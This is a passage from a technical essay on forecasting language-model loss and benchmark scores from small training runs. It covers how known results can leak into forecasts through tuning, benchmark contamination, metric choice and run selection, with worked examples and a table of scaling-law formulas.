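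Nothing suggests that the target leaked into Kaplan and colleagues' ladder. Their forecast was honest but wrong, largely because the tuning gap varied with scale. The later repair is more open to suspicion, because by 2024 researchers knew that the exponent was close to 0.5, and Porian and colleagues stopped making corrections once they reached that value. If the last row of the table had been 0.6, they might well have looked for another cause. The evidence that this didn't bias them is fairly good. They tuned for low loss, not a particular exponent, and settings tuned on RefinedWeb also gave 0.518 on OpenWebText2. They also trained one larger model, with 901 million parameters, using settings from their formulas, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. Their explanation of the exponent is probably right, but they arrived at it after the value was known.

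### Two different quantities to forecast

A forecaster can predict either the loss that one frozen recipe will give at the target scale or the lowest loss that anyone could reach there with that model family. Suppose the running example's recipe leaves the excess loss 5% above the best possible value at every scale. The weights add up to one, so this error carries through unchanged, and the forecast from the ladder is 1.973. That is correct if the laboratory trains the target with the same recipe, but it is too high as a forecast of the lowest reachable loss, which is still 1.956.

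The accurate law in Lourie and colleagues' experiment predicts the best reachable loss. Its test points are the lowest losses the sweep found at 268 million parameters, the best of 64 attempts. A laboratory with a $250,000 target run gets one attempt, so it should expect a higher loss than such a law predicts. Lourie and colleagues also tried to predict the loss of each reasonably good configuration from its settings, which is closer to what the laboratory needs. Their typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.08 bits per character, compared with about 0.0045 for the best losses.

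Confusing the two quantities produces errors that look like failures of the scaling law. If a laboratory tries hundreds of configurations on each rung of the ladder and then trains the target once, the target will tend to perform worse than forecast. If it uses default settings on the ladder and then has experts tune the target for weeks, the target can perform better than forecast.

Forecasting a frozen recipe removes most of the opportunities for a leak, because nobody searches for better settings after writing the recipe down. But the recipe may scale badly. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained repeatedly on a small collection of text. Earlier recipes for such training kept settings such as weight decay the same at every scale. On 100 million tokens of text, the fitted law for one of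 these recipes predicted a lowest loss of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOPs, and a higher loss with more compute. By adjusting the settings for scale and averaging several models together, Baron and colleagues got a loss below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOPs. Earlier studies had missed the problem because they stopped at small budgets, where the loss was still falling. A forecaster who fitted a simple power law to that part of the curve would have forecast an improvement that the recipe couldn't deliver. Training on each text only once doesn't cause this kind of overfitting, so the effect should be milder there.

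### When the target run changes midway

A recipe can also change after the forecast, while the target run is still going. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes an example. The team scaled up a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters. The loss spiked more often than it had at 8 billion or in trials at 70 billion, but for about 70,000 updates it recovered each time. The team lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2 at update 56,400. At update 72,200 they began limiting unusually large updates, but they accidentally turned this safeguard off for a few thousand updates. By update 80,000 they could no longer prevent the spikes.

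They first rebuilt the optimizer's internal state and restarted, which helped for only a few thousand updates. Switching to a different optimizer also failed. Then they changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which normalizes some of the vectors in the attention layers, and continued from the weights at update 80,000. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and stopped spiking.

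The team also changed the last phase after finding that the training data contained test questions from the GSM8K mathematics benchmark and that their method of shuffling text probably produced batches of related documents. They went back to update 160,000 and repeated the final 32,000 updates with a better shuffle and different mathematical text. Scores rose from 54.7 to 69.1 on GSM8K and from 29.3 to 42.7 on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

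A forecast registered before the first update would have been for the 8-billion-parameter recipe at a larger size, and nobody finished training that model. The repairs were sensible engineering, but the team made them in response to the loss and the scores, so they depended on the outcome. The last phase also has two finished versions, so a forecaster who had predicted a GSM8K score of 60 would have to choose which one to count, already knowing both scores. Adding QK-Norm to the small runs and refitting would be worse, because the team learned from the large run that it needed QK-Norm, and the 8-billion-parameter model had trained stably without it.

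### Fixing the tuning in advance

The most thorough remedy is a recipe that sets the hyperparameters by formula at every scale, leaving nothing to tune on the ladder or the target. Marin's Delphi models, the source of the registered forecast that came within 0.2%, follow such a recipe. Their optimizer holds each weight matrix at its initial size, so weight decay no longer needs to be set. A formula adjusts the learning rate for model size and training length. The length correction is (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. It multiplies the learning rate by 0.74 for the run of 7 billion tokens and by 0.19 for the largest run, which used 600 billion.

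Someone has to fit the formula first, and that takes compute. Porian and colleagues searched models of 5 to 108 million parameters to get their formulas for batch size and learning rate, then checked them on larger models. The search used 2.04×10^20 FLOPs, more than the 1.54×10^20 of the scaling experiment it was done for. They estimate that 1.44×10^19 would have been enough, but they could only estimate this after the search. Baron and colleagues searched 110 combinations of data, model size and number of passes over the data. They tested their formulas by refitting them only on runs with at most a sixteenth of a larger run's compute. The refitted formulas gave settings close to the best ones for the larger run and did much better than constant settings.

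Formulas also apply only under the conditions in which researchers fitted them. The learning rates that Porian and colleagues recommend differ by a factor of two to three from those of DeepSeek's similar formula, possibly because the two groups used different weight decay. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), which recalibrates another such formula for models below 59 million parameters, warns that comparing its predictions with measured optima is meaningless unless the optimizer and the schedule are fixed. A formula can itself leak information from beyond the ladder if its makers calibrated it on models as large as the target. That is harmless when the formula was published before the target run began, but it would spoil a replayed forecast whose cutoff precedes the formula's publication.

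A laboratory that prefers to search can declare its search budget for each rung beforehand: how many configurations and seeds it will try, from what ranges, and which result it will keep. But trying 256 configurations on every rung of the running example would take 2.8×10^23 FLOPs and cost about $700,000, nearly three times as much as the target run. Lourie and colleagues show how to divide a fixed budget more efficiently, using each rung's weight and the rate at which its tuning gap closes. The best division depends on how hard each rung is to tune. Suppose γ is 2 on the two smaller rungs and 1 on the two larger, and the spread of losses is the same fraction of the excess loss everywhere. With a tenth of the target's compute, about $25,000, their method gives roughly 283, 32, 13 and 8 configurations from the smallest rung to the largest. The 8 runs on the largest rung take about 80% of the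 compute. Lourie and colleagues have not yet run an experiment designed this way, and the weights assume a known floor.

A laboratory can roughly estimate the remaining gap from the search itself. When γ is 2, the gap halves each time the search doubles, so the remaining gap is about as large as the improvement found in the second half of the search. When γ is 1, it is about a third of that improvement. The estimate is only good if differences between seeds are small, but the laboratory can make it before the target run starts and use it to decide whether the ladder is ready.

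The last remedy is to do no tuning at the target scale, which means naming one configuration in advance and training it once, as Porian and colleagues did with their 901-million-parameter model. Skipping tuning does less harm at this scale than at smaller ones, because larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameter choices. The main difficulty arises when a run goes wrong. If Marin's team had kept to its original recipe at update 80,000, it would have had a clean test of a forecast but probably a ruined model, and no laboratory would accept that trade on an expensive run. A forecaster can allow for this by writing the permitted repairs into the recipe, such as lowering the gradient-clipping threshold whenever gradients exceed a stated size, and agreeing beforehand that any other change voids the forecast.

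## Benchmark reuse and the choice of metric

A laboratory that has frozen its recipe can still leak known results into its forecast through the way it measures the target run. Forecasting loss leaves little room for this, because a ladder usually has one loss on one held-out text. To forecast a benchmark score, the laboratory must choose a benchmark, a version of it, a scoring rule and a metric transformation, which is a function applied to the scores before fitting. Most well-known benchmarks are years old, so the people choosing have usually seen how dozens of models scored on them.

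Suppose the laboratory in the running example also wants to forecast the target's score on a benchmark with 1,000 questions. The lab decided beforehand to leave out the smallest run, which scores barely above zero. The runs at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs answer 10%, 20% and 35% of the questions correctly.

### Keeping the tasks that scaled

The simplest way to leak future information is to forecast only tasks that already look predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models in 2024, plotted each task's score against the models' loss, and sorted the plots by shape. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend.

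If a forecaster picks three of these tasks at random, there is about a 5% chance that all three scale predictably. A forecaster who has already seen the plots can choose three that do, and readers of the resulting paper would see three good forecasts out of three.

The 39% probably understates how many tasks improve smoothly, because some of the tests are tiny. Two have only 32 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, enough to hide a trend. Scores also depend on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another group's, where the questions had more answer options. Measuring the loss on a different text could even reverse which of two training corpora looked better. Someone who knows the results can therefore pick a favorable setup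 as well as a favorable task.

Selecting tasks does no harm if the selection rule doesn't depend on the target model's scores. Gadre and colleagues based their main analysis on 17 of the 46 tasks, keeping a task if at least one of their models with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Their target model had 6.9 billion parameters. If they set the 10-point threshold before seeing its scores, they would have kept the same 17 tasks whatever it scored. They also varied the threshold, and the error of the average forecast stayed below 10% until they had dropped most of the tasks. With all 46 tasks, the error was below 3%.

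Forecasts for single tasks can be much less accurate than the forecast of their average. For the target trained on C4, a web corpus, their forecast of the average error rate over the 17 tasks was off by 0.14%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, it was off by 80%, and on the science questions of ARC-Easy by 29%. A forecaster who chose whether to report the average or a single task after seeing the results could claim very different accuracies for the same set of forecasts.

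### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them. It changes the scores, so it can distort the trend even if the forecaster chose the benchmark honestly. Suppose the largest ladder run has memorized 10% of the invented benchmark and answers the rest as before. Its score rises from 35% to 41.5%. A straight line fitted to the three scores and extended to 10^23 FLOPs now predicts 71% for the target instead of 59%. If only the target has memorized those questions, its measured score is 63%, even though the forecast of 59% was correct for an uncontaminated model.

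Developers often discover contamination late, as Marin's team did when it found GSM8K questions in the data for its 32-billion-parameter model. Outsiders mostly have to guess whether a model's training data is contaminated. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) noticed that one of their five model families, INCITE, scaled a little differently from the others, and speculated that its training data contained benchmark questions.

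Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for changes in the trend itself. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should score below, which roughly estimates the best score available at that compute. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

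On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of 98%. On the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, too many of the new models beat it. In a separate fit, the best score available to a 13-billion-parameter model on those problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods and leaked questions would both raise scores in this way, and the curves can't separate the two effects.

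These checks are easier than a scaling forecast. Zhang and colleagues scored each curve only in the range of compute that both periods shared, so they extrapolated in time but not in scale. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

They also ran a direct test for contamination on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They compared each model's AIME score y with its score m on MATH-500, an older set of problems, by fitting

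logit(y) = α + β·logit(m) + γ·(1 if the model came out after the AIME questions, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into an unbounded scale. If models had trained on the AIME questions, later models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores suggest, and this shift, γ, should be positive. Across 90 models, γ was positive with a p-value of 0.15, so the shift could easily be due to chance. The study found no clear evidence of contamination but couldn't rule out a modest amount.

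The test can miss contamination or falsely indicate it. If newer models have also seen more copies of the MATH-500 questions, their inflated MATH-500 scores would hide the inflation on AIME. If developers got better at training models for competition problems, γ could be positive without any contamination.

### Revising a method against the same scores

Researchers try a method, read its test score, change the method and try again. Over many rounds, this adaptive reuse fits the method to the particular questions in the test, even if no model has been trained on them.

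The size of the problem depends on whether the researchers wrote their list of methods before seeing any scores. Treat the benchmark's n questions as a random sample from a large population of similar questions. The chance that one method's measured score differs from its true score by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2nτ²). For k methods fixed in advance, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

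τ = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 1,000 questions, the error τ is 4.3 points when testing one method and 6.4 points when testing a hundred. It grows like √(log k/n) for k methods and n questions, so it increases slowly as more methods are tested.

This calculation fails if each method depends on the scores of earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that a data set reused in the ordinary way can then support only about as many questions as it has data points. In the worst case the error grows like √(k/n), and the test set may be useless once k exceeds n.

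Suppose a researcher submits 100 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. Each set scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The researcher reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. Each set now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and combining the sets adds up these small advantages. The majority answers score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best of the 100 original sets. With 1,000 sets, the majority answers would score about 79%. The researcher knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

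*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. Researchers work freely on one set of data but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares each submitted method's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Researchers therefore learn very little about the held-out set, and the number of checks they can safely make grows exponentially with its size, as long as they don't overfit too often. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result reveals about any single record.

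*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) reports that such protective methods reduce the worst-case error to about k^(1/4)/√n. With 100 methods and 1,000 questions, that is 0.10 instead of 0.32, ignoring constant factors. But most people reuse benchmarks without this protection.

Measured overfitting has nevertheless been much smaller than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants repeatedly submit models to a public test set. It compared the public rankings with final rankings on fresh data and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle competitions in 2014 as clear evidence of the problem. Overfitting from hyperparameter tuning seems similarly mild. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that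 about 60% of hyperparameter searches showed no overfitting to the validation data that guided them.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their advantage would have shrunk on the new ones. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop.

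Arora and Zhang offer one explanation for why reuse does so little damage. They imagine an expert who knew everything in the field when the test was created but has learned nothing since. The number of bits needed to explain a model to this expert limits how much the model can have adapted to the test. ResNet-152, an image classifier, takes 426 bits by one of their counts. Its measured error on 50,000 images was 4.5%, and their formula puts the true error at no more than 7.4%. A forecaster has the same kind of information cutoff as this expert, so bits are a useful way to think about leaks in forecasting too. A free choice of 17 tasks out of 46 takes about 41 bits to describe, while a choice of one of ten possible thresholds takes about three.

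The reassuring results only partly apply to scaling forecasts. Recht and colleagues found that models kept their rankings on new test sets, but accuracy fell by as much as 15 points, and a forecaster has to predict the accuracy itself. The test sets also had thousands of examples, whereas researchers often check forecasting methods against the same few public sets of training runs.

### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

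A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation from loss to accuracy on twelve benchmarks. It starts with the log probability the model gives the correct answer among everything it could write next. The next step divides that probability by the total probability of the listed options. The model's answer is the option with the largest share, and it scores one point if correct.

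At each step they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was initially above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options reduced that to 40%, and converting them to right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit, was hardly better than the restricted probabilities.

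Accuracy is hard to forecast from loss mostly because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 1% to 2%, while the most likely wrong option rises from 0.5% to 3%. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which a loss curve doesn't show.

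These correlations are for single questions, and averaging over a benchmark removes much of the irregularity. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models and found smooth curves on all twelve of their benchmarks. This is compatible with the 39% because they used a single recipe over a wide range of compute, while Lourie, Hu and Cho counted many small or very difficult tasks. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some amount of compute, which varies by task.

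### One ladder, five forecasts

The metric transformation matters most when the extrapolation is long. Each row of the table shows a forecast made by transforming the accuracy Q, fitting a straight line to the invented benchmark's three transformed scores against the logarithm of compute, and extending the line to the target at 10^23 FLOPs.

| Transformation | Quantity on the straight line | Largest miss on the ladder | Forecast for the target |
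|---|---|---|---|
| None | Q | 1.7 points | 59% |
| Logit | ln(Q/(1 − Q)) | 0.2 points | 72% |
| Log error | ln(1 − Q) | 2.4 points | 52% |
| Log accuracy | ln(Q) | 0.9 points | 125% |
| Power law in log accuracy | ln(−ln(Q)) | 0.7 points | 62% |

The logits of the three scores are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.62. They average −1.40 and rise by 0.79 per decade of compute. The target is three decades above the middle run, so its logit is −1.40 + 3 × 0.79 = 0.97, which converts back to a score of 72%.

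Only log accuracy can be ruled out in advance, because it forecasts an impossible score of 125%. Among the others, the logit fits best, but its better fit to the ladder is little reason to prefer it. A score of 20% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could explain most of the misses. Of the remaining lines, only log error looks doubtful. That leaves forecasts from 52% to 72%.

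If the target scores 60%, the laboratory can publish the line fitted to untransformed scores and explain that it is the simplest choice. If the target scores 72%, it can publish the logit fit and explain that scores between 0 and 1 call for it. Both explanations are reasonable, which makes this leak hard to detect. The laboratory has to name the transformation before the target run, or at least commit to a list of candidates and a rule for combining them.

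The table's last row shows the law that Krajewski and colleagues use, −ln(Q) = A/C^α. They noticed in a preliminary exploration that log accuracy gave nearly straight lines. They then fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. If the exploration included the test runs, those runs influenced the choice of formula.

The transformation also corrects for guessing. Random answers to questions with four options score 25%, so Krajewski and colleagues rescale accuracy to (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), which turns a score of 40% into 20%. They estimate Q_random by averaging the scores of ten very small models. They also drop runs that score less than 5 points above chance. Near that cutoff, lucky runs are more likely to stay in the fit than unlucky ones, so the low end of the curve comes out a little too high.

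### Forecasting in two steps

Many forecasters predict accuracy in two steps instead of extrapolating it directly. They first use compute to predict a soft metric, such as the loss or the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes smoothly even when accuracy is near zero. Then they convert the soft metric to accuracy with a second curve.

In the running example, the loss at the three rungs is 3.016, 2.602 and 2.310. A straight line relating the logit of accuracy to the loss gives a forecast of 53% at the target's loss of 1.956, compared with 72% from the direct logit forecast. They differ because the loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor, by 0.71 between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs but by only 0.35 between 10^21 and 10^23. The 53% forecast assumes that accuracy also improves more slowly.

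Errors in the first step also carry through to the second. If the laboratory had assumed a floor of 1.4 instead of 1.6, it would have forecast a loss of 1.894 and an accuracy of 56%. A floor of 1.8 would have given a loss of 2.033 and an accuracy of 49%.

Krajewski and colleagues tested both approaches on the same runs. Their direct law had an average relative error of 1.96%, compared with 6.35% and 6.67% for two versions of the two-step method. They describe these as averages over all their benchmarks, but 1.96% equals the mean of the direct law's errors on just five multiple-choice benchmarks. Over all twelve benchmarks, its average error was 4.72%, including 9.67% on GSM8K and 13.43% on LBPP, a programming test. The five benchmarks are a fair basis for comparing the methods if every method was tested on them, but 1.96% is too optimistic as an estimate of the error on a new benchmark.

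The second step can use other people's models, an advantage the comparison leaves out. If every run on the ladder scores near chance, those runs can't be used to estimate how loss converts to accuracy. Held faced this problem in 2026 when forecasting the benchmark score of the largest Delphi model, and fitted the second curve to external models.

Whether such reference models may be stronger than the target depends on what the forecast is supposed to show. Their scores existed before the target run, so using them doesn't leak the target's result. The laboratory can still leak it by choosing the reference models after the run, because different models give different curves. But the information cutoff limits scale as well as date, and a stronger reference model exceeds the scale limit. A forecast that uses one can be prospective, and it can be useful to a laboratory that is catching up with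 others, but it gives no evidence that small runs alone could have predicted the score. A laboratory training the strongest model in the world can't make such a forecast, because no stronger reference models exist.

A curve borrowed from reference models overestimates the target's performance if those models have trained on the test questions and the target has not. The same happens if the reference models had further training in mathematics and the target is a plain pretrained model.

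### Making the benchmark easier

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a signal from weak models by giving them help. Their hints turn one benchmark into a series of easier ones, with a hint level H that is 0 for the original. They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Logit mixing combines the model's predictions for each next token with those of a stronger model, the teacher.

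They then fit one formula to the scores at every scale and hint level together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute, and σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped inverse of the logit. L and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is the score of models that can't do the task at all. A higher hint level H works like a larger model, and raising H by one has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. The forecast for the original benchmark sets H to 0 and C to the target's compute.

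On the Delphi ladder, models below 10^22 FLOPs solve only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems without help, while the largest model, at 10^23 FLOPs, solves 25.9%. A law fitted with logit mixing to models of up to 10^20 FLOPs predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks (GSM8K, AIME and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam), the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The ordinary curve does badly because scores near zero hardly constrain it. On one family, it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

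All the large models in this study had already finished training. Although the fitted constants came only from small runs, van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula to suit the hinted scores of whole families, including the largest models, so the reported errors are for reconstructing scores, not forecasting them. The decision to add random seeds raises a similar question. The logit-mixing forecasts missed by 10.2 points on average with the original ladder, which had a single seed at most budgets, and by 3.3 with extra seeds. Averaging over seeds is good practice, but there would have been less reason to train the extra runs if the first forecasts had been accurate.

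The better evidence is that the same approach worked in different settings. With truncation and masking, which need no teacher, the hinted forecast for the largest model beat the ordinary one in 17 of 19 comparisons. Logit mixing needs a teacher, which for Delphi was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt. The final forecast sets the teacher's contribution to zero, but the teacher still affects the curve that leads to that forecast. A forecaster should therefore treat the teacher like any other stronger reference model and name it in advance.

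### When the benchmark changes version

Organizers often replace a benchmark when models get too good at it or when they find mistakes in the questions. A forecaster with a trend on the old version then has to convert it to the new one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 and tested two such conversions using models with scores on both versions. He fitted

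g(new score) = α + β·g(old score)

where g is the chosen metric transformation. If β is 1, the new version only shifts every score by the same amount on that scale, and the old rate of progress still applies. Any other value changes the rate.

The first conversion is between two versions of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. For seven models, β was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that holds, five doublings on the old version, a factor of 32, become about six doublings on the new one, a factor of about 65.

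On the choice of metric, Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on log accuracy. Whether the pace of progress held steady or nearly doubled therefore depends on the transformation. A forecaster who converts an old trend after seeing the new scores can choose the transformation that makes the forecast match them.

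More data would narrow the choice, but little is available. With six or seven shared models, such a comparison can reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. Relating scores to scale is also difficult for the strongest systems, because developers often don't publish training compute. Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

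A laboratory can avoid the conversion by keeping the benchmark version it used on the ladder and running the target on that version, even if the organizers have since released a new one. If it also wants a forecast for the new version, it can run the whole ladder on the new questions before the target finishes.

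## Choosing the runs and the curves in advance

With the recipe and the metric fixed, the laboratory in the running example still has to decide which runs to use and which curve to fit to them. Neither decision requires any compute, so a researcher can try fifty combinations in an afternoon, each with its own forecast for the target, and publish only one.

### Which runs are eligible

An eligibility rule determines which runs enter the fit, and someone who has not seen the target's loss must be able to apply it. The runs it admits are the eligible runs. For the running ladder, the rule might look like this.

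| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scale | Fit every run from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs that followed the recipe. |
| Diverged runs | Restart once with a new seed. If that run diverges too, leave the rung out and say so. |
| Checkpoints | Use the final loss only, on the ladder and on the target. |
| Seeds | Train two seeds per rung and average them. |
| Odd losses | Keep every run that finished, however far it lies from the curve. |

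The ladder's losses fall within the information cutoff, so the laboratory is allowed to look at them while it writes the rule. Writing the rule before seeing them is safer, because a laboratory that wants to spend $250,000 on a target run usually hopes for a particular forecast.

To see how much excluding a run changes the forecast, suppose noise of about 1% shifts the four runs' losses from 3.600, 3.016, 2.602 and 2.310 to 3.64, 2.98, 2.62 and 2.30. The target's true loss is still 1.956. The next table shows the forecast with each run left out in turn, once with the floor known to be 1.6 and once with the floor estimated from the runs.

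| Run left out | Weights of the remaining runs | Forecast, floor known | Forecast, floor estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8, −0.1, 0.6, 1.3 | 1.948 | 2.01 |
| 10^18 | −1.17, 0.33, 1.83 | 1.959 | 1.76 |
| 10^19 | −0.86, 0.57, 1.29 | 1.947 | 1.89 |
| 10^20 | −0.71, 0.07, 1.64 | 1.942 | 2.03 |
| 10^21 | −1.67, 0.33, 2.33 | 1.955 | 2.26 |

The weights come from the same formula as before. Without the smallest run, the run at 10^19 FLOPs anchors the left end of the line, and its weight changes from −0.1 to −1.17. The forecast's uncertainty rises from 1.64σ to 2.20σ. With a known floor, every forecast in that column is still within 1% of the truth.

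The forecasts in the last column are much worse. With three runs and three unknown constants, the curve passes exactly through the points, so noise isn't averaged out and distorts the trend that the curve extends. Without the smallest run, the loss falls by 0.36 and then by 0.32. The fitted curve makes each further fall 0.32/0.36 = 89% of the one before, which gives 1.76 at the target and an impossible floor of −0.26. Without the largest run, the loss falls by 0.66 and then by 0.36, so each further fall is 55% of the one before and the forecast is 2.26.

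There is a plausible reason for each of these exclusions. The smallest run may be too small to follow the power law, and the largest may have had a loss spike. But a laboratory that already knows the target's loss can look for a reason to exclude whichever runs make the forecast less accurate, and it will usually find one.

### What happens when researchers change the selection

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this on real models in *Gemstones* (2025). They trained 22 models, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and shapes ranging from shallow and wide to narrow and deep, on 350 billion tokens each. They saved each model every 2 billion tokens and released more than 4,000 checkpoints. Because they kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, they could treat each checkpoint as a finished run.

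They then estimated the exponent that Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about, which describes how fast the best model size grows with compute, by fitting it to different parts of the same data. They used two methods. One fits a line through the best models at each level of compute, and the other fits the two-variable law and derives the exponent from its constants.

| Checkpoints fitted | Exponent, line through the best models | Exponent, two-variable law |
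|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Beyond 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After lowering the learning rate to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With an exponent of 0.46, a model trained with ten times the compute should be 2.9 times as large, and with 0.80 it should be 6.3 times as large. Both exponents come from the same training runs. The exponent from the two-variable law changed much less, which is a reason to prefer that law for this purpose, although on the full data its exponent is far from the other method's. These exponents describe how to split compute, and they affect a loss forecast less directly.

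McLeish and colleagues also tried a selection that would not seem like cheating. They picked their five models most similar to ones in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, at similar token counts, and fitted the two-variable law separately to those five and to their counterparts. The exponent fell from 0.70 to 0.63 for their models and rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for Hoffmann's.

The largest study of scaling-law practice also recommends starting with five models. Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM collected 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 laws to them, each time holding out the largest models in a family and predicting their loss. The fits were noisy. A single anomalous model could produce a large error, and in small families, using more compute on the ladder did not reliably reduce the error. They put the best typical error at 4%, about the level of the seed noise, and consider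 predictions with errors up to 20% still useful for many decisions.

Some of their advice can be used directly as eligibility rules. Adding checkpoints from the middle of each run improved the forecasts a good deal, as long as they discarded roughly the first 10%. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, the university's plain-language summary of the study, instead puts the cutoff at the first 10 billion tokens. Marin's 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model trained on only 7 billion tokens, so the 10% rule keeps most of its checkpoints, while the 10-billion-token rule discards all of them. A forecaster who writes only "we discard early checkpoints" can still choose either rule.

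The version of a run also matters. Pythia, a public family of language models, has two editions of its 6.9-billion-parameter model because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code. Choshen and colleagues report that the two editions' losses differ by 40%.

They also show that a forecaster can predict the target's final loss from about the first 30% of its training run. This can be good value, but it is a different kind of forecast. In the running example, it requires spending $75,000 on the target before predicting its loss, compared with $2,800 for the whole ladder. An eligibility rule should therefore specify whether forecasters may use the target's own early checkpoints.

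### The main families of curves

After choosing the runs, the forecaster needs a formula, and the table lists the main families. L, N, D, C and Q keep their earlier meanings, E is always the floor, and the other letters are constants to fit.

| Family | Formula | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A·C^(−α) | 3 |
| Additive law | L = E + a/N^α′ + b/D^β | 5 |
| Kaplan's coupled law | L = [(n/N)^(p/q) + d/D]^q | 4 |
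| Skaling | L = E + (a/N^α′ + b/D^β)^k | 6 |
| Farseer | L = exp(a₃N^r + b₃) + exp(a₂N^q + b₂)·D^(−exp(a₁N^p + b₁)) | 9 |
| Broken power law | L = E + a·C^(−b)·∏(1 + (C/eᵢ)^(1/sᵢ))^(−gᵢsᵢ) | 3, plus 3 per break |
| Log-quadratic surface | ln L = c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃x² + c₄xy + c₅y², with x = ln N and y = ln D | 6 |
| Sigmoid, for scores | Q = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − m))) + b | 4 |

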